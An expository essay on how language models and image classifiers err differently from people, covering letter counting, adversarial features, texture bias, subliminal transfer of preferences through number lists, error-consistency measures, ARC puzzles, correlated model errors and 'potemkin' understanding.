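For a long time, large language models answered that "strawberry" contains two r's. Rabe, Clymo and Dong (2026) show in *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* that GPT-4 receives the word as three tokens, "str", "aw" and "berry". The embeddings of these tokens contain information about letters only if the model learned it during training. A person can count the r's on the page, but the model has to recall that "str" contains one r and "berry" two, and then add them up.

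A person would face a similar task if asked how often the letter "e" occurs in the English name of the number 77. The digits contain no letters, so the person first has to spell out "seventy-seven" and can then count the four e's.

Models can learn spelling because it helps them predict text that contains typing errors, rhymes, abbreviations and words spelled out letter by letter. But they have to learn it separately for each token, and a word's tokens can change with its capitals and punctuation. "STRAWBERRY" is split into "ST", "RAW", "B" and "ERRY", and the versions of the word that Rabe and colleagues list involve 22 different tokens.

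Even so, models learn spelling well. When McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to spell 1,000 words that are single tokens, it got 99.9% right. So the model can usually retrieve the letters, but has difficulty using them all at once. Spelling a word only requires producing one letter after another, whereas counting letters without writing anything down requires retrieving the letters of several tokens and adding up the matches in a single pass through the model's layers. Spelling the word out first makes counting much easier because each letter then becomes its own token.

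Rabe and colleagues tested how much it matters that a model's input doesn't show the letters in each token. They trained pairs of small models on the same data and added information about each token's letters to the embeddings of one model in each pair. In the largest pair, with under a billion parameters, this raised accuracy on counting letters from 12.6% to 27.4%. Neither model could spell any word backwards. The added information clearly helped with counting, but the improved model still got nearly three-quarters of the counts wrong, so tokens are only part of the explanation.

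*Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (2025) reports that GPT-4o often miscounted the r's in a sample of 7,790 English words. Newer models have improved, and *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, says the failure on "strawberry" lasted "until recently". Rabe and colleagues agree that many models now answer the standard "strawberry" question correctly, but found that small variations still caused errors in recent ones. Because the question is so famous, a model may have memorized the answer, so a correct reply is poor evidence that it can count letters. A reasoning model should rarely miscount an ordinary word if it writes out the letters, but it is more likely to do so if it answers immediately because the question looks easy.

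Fluent readers also process common words as units. In a well-known puzzle, people count the f's in a short sentence and typically miss the ones in "of". Once they know this, they can look again and find them. A model never receives the individual letters, so it can't check them this way and has to rely on spellings it learned in training.

### Patterns that people can't see

Although tokens hide information that people can see, networks can also pick up information in their input that people miss. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that many adversarial examples, which are slightly altered inputs that make a network fail, contain real information about the categories. These examples had previously seemed to be mere malfunctions.

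In the main experiment, researchers changed the pixels of each training photograph very slightly until a trained classifier assigned it to a randomly chosen category. They then labelled the photograph with that category. For example, a photograph might still look like a dog to a person but be labelled "cat". Nearly all the pictures therefore looked mislabelled. The researchers trained a new network on these pictures alone and tested it on normal photographs with the correct labels. On CIFAR-10, it got about 63% right, compared with 10% for guessing.

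The visible animals were unrelated to the labels, so the network can only have learned from the tiny changes. Those changes must resemble something in ordinary photographs of cats, or they would not have helped in the test. By contrast, when Zhang and colleagues trained networks on purely random labels, accuracy on new pictures was no better than guessing.

Later papers limit the claim. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether these patterns are useful in general or only for the kind of training that revealed them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that some adversarial examples don't use such patterns and are blind spots of one set of parameters. The experiment by Ilyas and colleagues is strong evidence that the patterns exist, but it doesn't show that they cause every failure of this kind.

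People are also slightly sensitive to such changes. In a 2023 study, Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues showed people two slightly altered versions of a picture and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. Participants chose the version altered towards "cat" a little more often than they would by chance. Unlike a network, though, they didn't mistake the picture for a cat.

### Texture before shape

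Networks rely on some patterns that people can see but give less weight. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) showed people and networks pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another. People overwhelmingly went by the shape. But given a cat with the skin of an elephant, a standard network assigned a 63.9% probability to "Indian elephant", and its next two choices were a kind of lemur and a black swan.

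Training rewards a network for giving the right label, whatever features it uses. In ordinary photographs, a patch of elephant skin nearly always means an elephant, and small filters can detect a texture more easily than an outline that spans the picture. To test whether the network's design forces it to rely on texture, the team repainted the training pictures in the styles of different paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the category. The same type of network then learned to use shape, and it also handled distorted pictures better. The bias toward texture therefore depends on the training data and is not inevitable in this type of network.

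The bias toward texture has become much weaker in some later systems. Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues (2023) reported that when a very large transformer-based classifier labeled a picture by either its shape or its texture, it used shape 87% of the time, compared with about 96% for people. In the same year, Priyank Jaini and colleagues used the image generator Imagen as a classifier by checking which description best helped it remove noise from a picture, and it used shape 99% of the time. Training on noisy pictures may have this effect because heavy noise destroys fine texture before it destroys outlines. An image generator can therefore recognize objects by their overall shape and still draw a hand with an extra finger.

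### A preference passed on through numbers

Alex Cloud and colleagues (2025) found an even stranger hidden signal, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell one model, the "teacher", that it loves cats, and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard every reply that contains anything except numbers in the right format. Then they train a "student", a fresh copy of the same model without the instruction, on about 10,000 of the remaining replies. In some cases, when asked for its favourite animal, the student names cats far more often than it did before training.

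*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. The instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's activations in a certain direction. In that model, the shift also slightly changes the probabilities of unrelated tokens. For example, it might raise the probability of "378" from 1% to 1.2% and lower that of "512". Training makes the student imitate many of these small differences. It can do this easily by shifting its own activations in the same direction, which also makes it love cats. When the team removed this direction from the teacher before it wrote the numbers, the effect almost disappeared. Undoing the shift in the trained student removed over half of the effect.

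This also explains why the two models normally have to start from the same base model. In another model, a direction for cats would favour different numbers, so the teacher's lists wouldn't push the student towards it. But the requirement isn't absolute. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, compared students with control models trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher, mostly using small models with 160 million parameters:

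| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise in the animal's probability among these |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting values, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting values and order | 19% | 0.8 points |

Transfer between different models therefore exists, but it is usually weak when the signal consists of numbers.

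Researchers also disagree about how much the effect depends on the training method. Most experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original matrix W₀ unchanged and adds the product of two much thinner matrices:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

Here, α sets the size of the change, and the rank r limits how many independent directions it can use. Nief and colleagues found that the effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and vanished when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on the instructions at the start of the test. With a rank of 32, a student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the test began with the same standard instructions as the training, but in only 12.9% without them. The untrained model mentioned wolves in 8.9%.

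Tang and colleagues got the effect while training all the parameters of a small model, so "artifact" may be too strong a word. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) found that the effect is typically absent in that setting but can be strong when the way the parameters can change is restricted. A likely reason is that an unrestricted student can learn the number frequencies directly, whereas a restricted one has to find a simple change that accounts for all of them. A bias toward simple solutions usually helps a network generalize, but here the simplest solution includes a preference that nobody intended to teach.

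It is less clear which feature of the numbers transmits the preference. When researchers shuffled the teacher's numbers between replies, the effect in larger chat models mostly disappeared, which suggests that the order matters. Tang and colleagues instead drew each number independently, keeping only how often the teacher used it, and their smallest models still showed 40–92% of the effect. In models with a billion parameters, 5–36% remained. In either case, deleting every mention of cats from the data doesn't necessarily remove the preference.

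People pick up accents, gestures and moods from each other without noticing, but an observer can see or hear what they are copying. People do not become fond of cats by reading a list of numbers written by someone who loves them. A student model can acquire its teacher's preference for cats from such a list, mainly because it starts as an exact copy of the teacher, with the same accidental links between cats and numbers. No two people, including identical twins, have brains that are exact copies of each other.

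## Whether models and people fail on the same problems

A model and a person who both get 80% on a test may have failed the same questions or largely different ones. If they failed the same ones, those questions are probably hard for any solver. If they failed different ones, they probably solve the questions in different ways, so experience with people is a poor guide to where the model will go wrong.

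### Agreement beyond accuracy

Two good solvers agree on most questions simply because both are usually right. To correct for this, Robert Geirhos, Kristof Meding and Felix Wichmann introduced a measure called error consistency in *Beyond accuracy* (2020), which compared image classifiers with people:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two solvers agree on an item if both get it right or both get it wrong. Their expected agreement is how often two independent solvers with the same accuracies would agree. κ (kappa) is 0 if the two solvers agree only as often as expected and 1 if they always agree.

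Suppose two solvers are each right 95% of the time. If they are independent, both will be right on 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of the items and both wrong on 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%, so they will agree on 90.5%. If they in fact agree on 93%, then:

κ = (0.93 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.26

The difference between 90.5% and 93% looks trivial, but it is large in terms of errors. On a test with 1,000 items, each solver fails 50:

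| | Items both fail | Items only one fails | Agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent solvers | 2.5 | 95 | 90.5% | 0 |
| The example | 15 | 70 | 93% | 0.26 |
| Identical errors | 50 | 0 | 100% | 1 |

The measure has two limitations. It ignores which wrong answer a solver gives, so two solvers count as agreeing if one mistakes a bear for a dog and the other mistakes it for an oven. It also has a lower maximum when the solvers differ in accuracy, because the weaker one must fail some items that the stronger one gets right. For example, κ is 0 between a model that makes no mistakes and any person who makes some.

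### Silhouettes

In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) applied the measure to 45 vision models, from ordinary image classifiers to versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini. The models had to assign each of 80 black silhouettes to one of 16 categories, such as "bear" or "bicycle". Silhouettes have no texture, so the models had to recognize the outlines. The human answers came from ten observers in the study by Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues that found image classifiers were biased towards texture.

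The observers were right 71.9% of the time on average, and 34 of the 45 models did better. Agreement between pairs of observers averaged κ = 0.489. Of the 34 more accurate models, 30 agreed with the observers less than the observers agreed with each other, typically reaching about 78% of that level. The other four, all commercial models, matched or exceeded it, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. A model's accuracy only weakly predicted how human-like its errors were. LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small open model, was less accurate than the observers, but its errors were closer to theirs than those of any open vision-language model that outscored them.

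Accuracy limits how high κ can be, so Athreya and Malladi's argument that accuracy leaves κ free to vary is true only up to a point. If a person gets 72% of the silhouettes right and a model gets 90%, their κ can't exceed 0.44, even if the model never fails an item that the person gets right. Some models may therefore have fallen below the human level partly because they were so accurate. This can't explain the whole gap, since several commercial models were as accurate as the four leaders but had a lower κ.

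The sample of 80 images is also small, so the margins of error are wide, and the result for Claude Opus 4.6 is compatible with ordinary human agreement. The ten observers differed a lot among themselves, with κ ranging from 0.15 to 0.81 between pairs, so there was no single human pattern for a model to match. Models that resembled people on silhouettes also did not reliably resemble them on other tasks. Athreya and Malladi tested how models group colours and objects as well, and the models closest to people on one task were often unremarkable on another.

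### Wrong rules in grid puzzles

Error consistency measures whether two solvers fail on the same problems, but not how they fail. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) looked for the rules behind wrong answers. They used ARC-AGI-1, a collection of puzzles that each show a few pairs of coloured grids, usually two to five. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, the rule is to colour the least common shape red and all the others blue. The most common wrong answer was to colour the rightmost shape red, which fits the first two examples but not the third.

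To find such rules automatically, the team started from a program that solves the puzzle. They then used Gemini, Google's language model, to propose changes to up to eight lines of the program to try to produce a particular wrong answer. They ran each altered program and kept it only if its output matched that answer, allowing up to two mismatched cells in larger grids.

This method reproduced 49.1% of the 7,402 wrong answers that remained in a dataset of over 1,700 people after blank grids, copied grids and probable slips of the mouse were removed. A match means that the answer follows from a rule close to the correct one, so about half of these errors were probably not random. It doesn't prove that the person followed that particular rule, since two different programs fitted a typical wrong answer.

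The rules behind people's errors tended to be simpler than the correct ones. In one puzzle, the solver must try eight rotations and reflections of a pattern and pick the one that fits the surrounding cells. Some people apparently used a single fixed reflection or rotation instead, which makes 14 lines of the correct program unnecessary. The method can shorten a program but never lengthen it, so the team also applied it to correct answers as a control. On the puzzles with solutions written by people, programs for wrong answers were 19.1% shorter than the originals, compared with 5.2% for correct answers.

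About 21% of the wrong answers that the method reproduced came from incomplete rules, which fitted some of the examples but not all. On the same set of puzzles, 41% of these partial rules fitted the first example or first few examples, and only 17% fitted the last. People may have stopped checking once a rule seemed to work, although puzzle designers may also often put the simplest examples first. Another 1.7% of the reproduced wrong answers came from rules that fitted every example and were arguably as valid as the official ones.

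In the largest category, at 45.2%, the rules used the right operation but based it on the wrong attribute, for example choosing the red shape by its position instead of its rarity.

The team then tested two reasoning models, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B, on the 400 puzzles that had human-written solutions. They ran GPT-OSS-120B at three effort levels, which control how much reasoning it writes before answering.

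| Solver | Average accuracy | Wrong answers reproduced | Extra shortening compared with the control | Wrong attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 59.9% | 52.5% | 13.9% | 45.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 80.6% | 51.5% | 11.9% | 63.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | 72.3% | 54.4% | 18.6% | 61.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium effort | 51.0% | 59.3% | 23.3% | 49.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low effort | 25.0% | 62.8% | 29.3% | 42.6% |

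In the last two columns, the models' figures come from 56 puzzles that people and all four model configurations sometimes failed, while the figures for people come from the whole set. The first row is therefore only roughly comparable with the others. The trend among the models is clearer, with GPT-OSS-120B's wrong rules becoming simpler and explaining fewer of the examples as effort decreased. Partial rules accounted for 20.2% of its reproduced errors at low effort, compared with 40.0% for Qwen, the most accurate model.

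LeGris and colleagues connect this to satisficing, Herbert Simon's term for settling on a solution that is good enough instead of searching for the best one. The comparison is reasonable because a person or model that stops searching early should end up with a simple rule that explains only part of the evidence. Limited search could therefore produce similar errors in very different systems.

To test how similar the errors were, the team trained classifiers to tell human errors from model errors by the changes in the programs. Given one of each from the same puzzle, guessing would identify which was which 50% of the time. The classifiers were right 68–77% of the time for GPT-OSS-120B at low and medium effort. For Qwen and for GPT-OSS-120B at high effort, both of which beat average human accuracy, they were right 57–63% of the time, which was not reliably better than guessing. More accurate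 models also make fewer errors for the classifiers to learn from, so the test may have missed some differences. The differences it found were small. Models were more likely to insert an arithmetic step, such as doubling a number, while people were more likely to leave out a step that draws or colours something.

But people and models mostly had trouble with different puzzles. Across all 400 puzzles, the rank correlation between people's success rates and those of each model configuration was only 0.30–0.34, compared with 0.49–0.82 between configurations. Three of the four configurations use the same model, which probably explains the highest correlations, but even the lowest correlation between configurations is well above those between people and models. A puzzle that is easy for people can therefore be hard for a model, even though their wrong rules may be similar on a puzzle that both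 fail.

The evidence that people and models make similar errors has important gaps. The method misses about half of the human errors, and these could be the ones in which people and models differ most. Because it can replace lines but not add them, it probably misses errors that make a rule more complicated, which favours the finding that wrong rules are simple. The direct comparison is limited to 56 puzzles that every kind of solver sometimes failed, although LeGris and colleagues found similar trends among all the models' errors. Gemini sorted the errors into categories. When tested on 148 artificial errors whose category was known, the whole procedure assigned the right one in 65–76% of cases, so small differences between the percentages don't mean much.

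### Stories, documents and digits

Studies of other tasks have found anything from close agreement between models and people to almost none. The strongest evidence for similarity comes from *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026). Abductive reasoning means finding the best explanation for something. In one of the 160 items, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and later the performers have to make something look like part of the act. Solvers had to choose whether this was because Alec had jumped up in front of everyone or because his phone had rung during a performance (the official answer).

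The 120 participants were right 78.8% of the time. Their accuracy was 82.5% on the items that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 got right and 47.8% on the items it got wrong. Across the items, the share of eight models that answered correctly correlated at 0.67 with the share of people who did. The reasoning models also tended to write more on items that took people longer to answer, even after Arthur accounted for the length of the text.

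Arthur takes the shared errors as evidence against memorization, since models that had memorized the answers should have got nearly everything right. But the dataset has been public since 2020, and he can't rule out that some of it was in the training data. A bigger problem may be that some items have debatable official answers. People scored 48.7%, about what guessing would give, on the items that at least three quarters of the models failed. If the official answers to some of these items are debatable, the agreement between people and models reflects a weakness of the test more than a shared way of reasoning. The correlation also compares averages over many people and several models, which reduces the effect of individual differences, so it can't be compared directly with a κ between two solvers.

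*Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) found much less agreement in a practical task. People and models used the same keyword search to answer questions from 800 PDF documents, such as financial reports and court papers. People and Gemini 3 Pro both got 82.2% right, but their κ was only 0.24. People solved 54 questions that the model missed, and the model solved 53 that people missed. Pairs of models with similar accuracy had a κ of about 0.43. How low 0.24 is depends on how well two people would agree on these questions. In the silhouette test, at least one pair of observers reached only 0.15.

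People solved about half of the questions with their first search, while Gemini 3 Pro solved about 12% that way and caught up by searching repeatedly. When only the person failed, in 64% of cases they had found the right page but misread it, which the researchers attribute to attention fatigue. The model failed as often because it didn't find the right document as because it misread the page.

This may also explain why the results on stories were so different. Choosing a plausible explanation for an awkward moment at a fair requires everyday knowledge, which models have learned from people's writing, along with its misleading associations. Searching hundreds of documents depends more on attention and strategy, and training on human text doesn't give a model human weaknesses in those areas.

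The clearest difference between models and people is in short-term memory. *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (Wang, Tomlin and colleagues, 2026) tested 50 people and nine language models on ten memory tasks. People could repeat 6.88 digits on average, while every model could look back at the list through attention and repeated up to 20 digits perfectly. Telling the models to imitate a participant in a psychology experiment made no difference on this task.

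The team then made the models forget, either by reminding them that people have limited memory or by letting them keep only four short notes. This brought the models' scores closer to people's, but their mistakes still followed different patterns. Models given the reminder typically got one or two digits wrong in the middle of the list, and 87% of their wrong answers had the correct length, compared with 55% of people's. Models limited to four notes often stopped early. After a wrong digit, the next digit was also wrong 71% of the time for people, 56% for models with the reminder, and 94% for models with the notes. A model can therefore match people's average score on a task and still make different kinds of mistakes.

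Examiners can infer a good deal about how well someone understands a concept from a few well-chosen questions, because they know from long experience where people go wrong. This inference is weaker for a solver that makes different mistakes. A model may even pass such a test and then misapply the concept, a failure that some researchers call a potemkin.

### Recovering from false conclusions

How solvers respond to a mistake is as important as the mistake. Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026), in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, studied this with ARC-AGI-3, a set of games in which players have to discover the rules and the goal without instructions. They recorded 64 people thinking aloud while they played and compared them with published records of language models. The models used additional software to help them remember what they had seen, build a model of the game and plan.

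In 144 successful games, the team found 15 times when a person accepted a false conclusion about the rules. One player believed that a shape had to enter another shape before its length could change, then discovered that clicking its white end was enough. People later corrected 11 of the 15 (73%), while models corrected 451 of 593 (76%) in 119 successful games.

The similar rates offer some support for the idea that models can revise a belief in light of evidence. But with only 15 human cases, the true rate for people could be very different. Both rates also come from games that the player eventually won, which probably makes recovery look more common than it is. Models average about five false conclusions per game, and people average one in every ten games, but this doesn't show that models were wrong more often, because they write out their beliefs as explicit claims in notes and code,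 while people leave much unsaid even when thinking aloud.

Other differences in the records may be more informative. In half of their games, people described a rule vaguely but usefully, such as by saying that an enemy "follows" the player without giving details of its delay. Models did this in only 14.3% of their games, and one model noted the exact rows and eight-step cycle of a patrolling enemy. Of the actions people took to gather information, 41% were exploration without a particular hypothesis, compared with 11% for models. The style of the models' notes could contribute to both differences. People also made 136 recorded slips in carrying out an action, such as clicking just outside a button, while models made seven. Liu and colleagues used a language model for much of the labelling, though the samples they checked by hand were at least 97% correct.

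### Wrong answers that models share

In both the grid puzzles and the document search, models agreed more with each other than with people. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models give the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions. This addresses one of the limitations of κ, which treats all wrong answers alike. They used results from two public leaderboards:

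| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same answer when both are wrong | Expected from random choice among wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Models shared more errors when they came from the same company or had the same basic design. Surprisingly, more accurate models also shared more errors, even when their companies and designs differed. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

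The comparison with random choice exaggerates how unusual it is for models to agree on wrong answers. Test writers try to make wrong options tempting, and some options are more tempting than others. Suppose that solvers who get a question wrong choose its three wrong options with probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%. When two such solvers are both wrong, they will agree 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 54% of the time, even if they choose independently. People tempted by the same options would also agree more often than random choice predicts. To show that models share errors in a way that people don't, researchers would need human answers to the same questions.

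Models sometimes appear to share an error because the test question is flawed. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined a test of over 12,000 questions and found 160 that all 37 of its models got wrong. On seven of these, at least 36 models chose the same answer. In six of the seven, the official answer was wrong or more than one option was correct. Such cases were exceptional, but they suggest one reason why accurate models might agree more in their mistakes. As models improve, they stop failing on ordinary questions, so flawed and misleading ones make up a growing share of the questions they still get "wrong". Models also learn from much of the same web text, so they could all pick up any misconception that is common there.

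The rates found by Kim and colleagues also don't measure how often two models fail together. If two models fail the same 10 questions out of 100 and give the same wrong answer to six of them, the rate is 60%, even if there are 30 other questions that only one of them fails. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore uses a measure that divides the number of shared wrong answers by the number of questions that at least one model gets wrong. In this example, the result is 15% (6/40) with the 30 separate failures and 60% (6/10) without them.

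Shared errors cause problems when people use one model to check another. Kim and colleagues had a strong model grade other models' answers by comparing them with its own. It overrated weaker models because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own, and it underrated stronger models because it rejected correct answers that differed from its own. The effect was often larger for models from the same company as the grader. Checking an answer with another model is therefore less useful than checking it with an equally accurate solver whose errors are independent.

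The team also simulated 20 firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If each firm ranked applicants at random, 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%, would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank them, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable for the job, and competent human recruiters would have rejected them too. But an applicant whom one model wrongly rejects is much less likely to be accepted by the next than if the firms' decisions were independent.

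## Correct definitions followed by wrong applications

An exam designed for people may be a poor test of a language model, because the model's errors only partly resemble human ones. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) formalized this concern in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* and tried to measure how often models define a concept correctly and then misapply it.

### Why a few questions can be enough

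People misunderstand a concept in only a few regular ways, out of countless possible ones. Someone who believes that the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will make the same mistake in every haiku they write, so a single question can expose the misunderstanding.

Mancoridis and colleagues define an interpretation of a concept as a function f that labels every relevant text as valid (1) or invalid (0). The texts can be examples, such as poems, or proposed definitions. The correct interpretation is f*, and Fₕ is the set of interpretations that people can have. A keystone set S is a set of texts, with none to spare, for which:

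if f is in Fₕ and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

A person who judges all the keystone texts correctly must therefore have the right concept. As an invented example, suppose that people have only three interpretations of a haiku:

| Interpretation | A: 5-7-5 poem about a pond | B: 5-8-5 poem | C: 3-3-3 poem | D: 5-7-5 poem about traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-7-5 (correct) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
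| 5-8-5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Any three lines | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Among people, only those with the correct interpretation reject B, so B is a keystone by itself, and A and C together are another. Once a person has rejected B, an examiner doesn't need to ask about the other poems. But a model might have an interpretation that no person has. After rejecting B, it could judge the other three poems in eight ways, seven of which are wrong. For example, it might accept A but reject D because most haikus in its training data are about nature.

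A model has "potemkin understanding" if it judges every keystone text correctly but its interpretation still differs from f*. Each text that such a model misjudges is a potemkin, named after the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. Keystones are a valid test for models if models can have only the interpretations in Fₕ.

In the best-known example from Mancoridis and colleagues, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. The researchers then gave it a four-line poem whose first line ended in "out" and whose third line was missing its last word. GPT-4o filled the gap with "soft". When they asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft", it correctly answered no.

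If a person gave this explanation, an examiner would normally infer that they could fill the gap, or at least that they would not choose a word they could tell was wrong, but that inference fails for the model. The model may have chosen "soft" over a word that fit the rhyme scheme because "soft" is likely in a line about a sitting cat and nearly rhymes with "frost" in the line before.

### Seven models and 32 concepts

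To measure how common such failures are, the team tested seven models on 12 literary techniques, 9 concepts from game theory and 11 psychological biases. Each model first defined every concept. The researchers judged 94.2% of the 224 definitions correct and treated a correct definition as the keystone. They then gave the models three kinds of task:

- **Classifying:** deciding whether an example fits the concept.
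- **Generating:** writing an example that meets extra conditions, such as a passage about friendship that uses dialogue and the word "gravity".
- **Editing:** changing or completing an example so that it fits the concept, or no longer does.

The potemkin rate is based on the share of wrong answers about concepts that the model had defined correctly. It averaged 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for generating and 0.40 for editing. The classification rate is not directly comparable with the other two because it is doubled. Guessing gets half of all yes-or-no questions wrong, so doubling makes a rate of 1 equal to chance. A classification rate of 0.55 therefore means that 27.5% of the answers were wrong, while 0.40 on the other tasks means 40%. The table gives the share of wrong answers, without doubling, for all three tasks.

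| Model | Classifying | Generating | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.5% | 23% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 26.5% | 38% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.5% | 38% | 36% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 28.5% | 43% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27% | 41% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning model) | 23.5% | 39% | 52% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 33% | 62% | 52% |

Some of these errors may have little to do with understanding the concept. In game theory, Gemini and Qwen failed every generation task. One such task was to construct a game in which a player's equilibrium strategy is to choose the first of two actions with a given probability, and someone who understands the concept could easily get the arithmetic wrong. Four of the literary concepts, including the haiku, depend on syllables or sounds, which a model's tokens don't show.

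Claude 3.5 made no mistakes when it generated or edited examples of psychological biases, but it got 31% of the classifications wrong. In the classification task, models had to decide whether the writer of a Reddit post showed a bias such as "naive cynicism", and the correct answer was the majority view of three psychologists. Claude may have failed to recognize biases that it could illustrate, but experts could also reasonably disagree about some of the posts.

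A teacher would rarely trust a definition alone, so Mancoridis and colleagues also tried requiring correct classifications along with the definition. They then counted a concept as understood if the model answered ten further classification questions correctly. The average score was 0.19 after a correct definition alone and 0.40 after a correct definition and four correct classifications, which they call a modest gain.

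I think it is more informative than that. If a model had a 72.5% chance of being right on every question, it would get ten in a row right only 4% of the time (0.725¹⁰), and earlier correct answers would make no difference. The higher scores suggest that models handle some concepts reliably and others badly, and that a few extra questions help to tell which are which. (The analysis leaves out models that did no better than chance.)

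### Models that reject their own answers

A model that misapplies a concept may have a wrong but consistent idea of it, or it may have conflicting ideas. A test of nine models was designed to distinguish the two. Each model wrote five examples and five non-examples of each concept, then was shown each text in a separate query and asked whether it fitted the concept. The incoherence score is twice the share of texts on which the model contradicted itself.

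Another automated procedure started from questions in MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions. When a model answered one correctly, it had to write five related questions, answer them and grade its own answers. In one case, a Claude model correctly identified second cousins. It then wrote a question about two people whose parents' grandfathers were brothers and correctly answered that they were third cousins, but marked this answer wrong when grading it.

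The procedure is meant to give a lower bound on the number of errors. If a model rejects its own answer, either the answer or the grade must be wrong. But if it accepts its own wrong answer, the procedure doesn't count the error. Since a model could avoid disagreement by approving everything, it also had to write a subtly wrong version of each answer, which it should then reject.

The average incoherence score was 0.22, and the average potemkin rate from the grading test was 0.62. The table again gives the plain shares, which are half of these scores.

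| Model | Contradicted its own example | Gave the wrong grade |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32% | 23% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30.5% | 18% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 9.5% | 41% |
| o1-mini (reasoning model) | 8% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.5% | 19% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 6.5% | 41% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 4.5% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning model) | 2% | 25% |
| o3-mini (reasoning model) | 1.5% | 33% |
| Average | 11% | 31% |

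The argument for a lower bound supports the 31%, not the doubled figure of 0.62, and it is weaker for the deliberately wrong answers. If a model tries to add an error but leaves the answer correct, a grader is right to accept it, yet the procedure counts a failure. The model has failed to follow an instruction, which doesn't necessarily mean it misunderstands what a second cousin is.

The two tests also rank the models differently. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 contradicted their own examples most often but were among the best at grading, while o3-mini almost never contradicted itself but got a third of its grades wrong. The tests therefore can't both be good measures of a single quality called understanding. It makes sense that the reasoning models had low incoherence, since they can check an example before they give it. But Gemini 2.0 Flash also had low incoherence and isn't a reasoning model,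 and a model can be coherent by making the same mistake both times.

### The same gap in people

Experts labelled many of the test examples and judged some of the models' answers, but no group of people defined the concepts and then tried to apply them. Mancoridis and colleagues reply that the tasks aren't too hard, and show mistakes that a person who understood the concept would not make. But they selected those mistakes to illustrate the point, so those examples don't show how often people would fail.

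*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also objects to the missing comparison, although its author doubts that people would get 20–30% wrong. The post also criticizes the doubling of scores, but it wrongly halves the rates for generating and editing, which the researchers had not doubled. Its more important objection is that students can memorize a definition and pass an exam without understanding much. MIT Technology Review's *Large language models aren't people* likewise notes that exams don't always reflect what students can do.

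The best evidence for such a gap in people comes from physics teaching. In 1992, David Hestenes, Malcolm Wells and Gregg Swackhamer published the Force Concept Inventory, a multiple-choice test about everyday situations that requires no calculation. In one question, a large truck collides with a small car. By Newton's third law, they exert equal forces on each other. Many students who can state this law still answer that the truck exerts the greater force.

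Ordinary teaching often does little to change this. Richard Hake (1998) collected students' scores from before and after physics courses, mostly on this test. In 14 traditional courses, students gained on average only 23% of the points they had missed at the start. A class that began at 45% would finish at about 58%.

If people can state a law and still misapply it, stating the law isn't a keystone, and correctly defining other concepts may not be one either. This is a serious problem for the benchmark, because a model that defines a concept and then misapplies it would not have a potemkin in the strict sense if some people do the same.

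The formal definition also counts slips as misunderstandings. If a tired poetry teacher miscounts the syllables of one haiku, her interpretation differs from f*, but nobody would conclude that she doesn't understand haikus. To separate slips from misunderstandings, researchers would have to repeat questions and look for a pattern in the errors.

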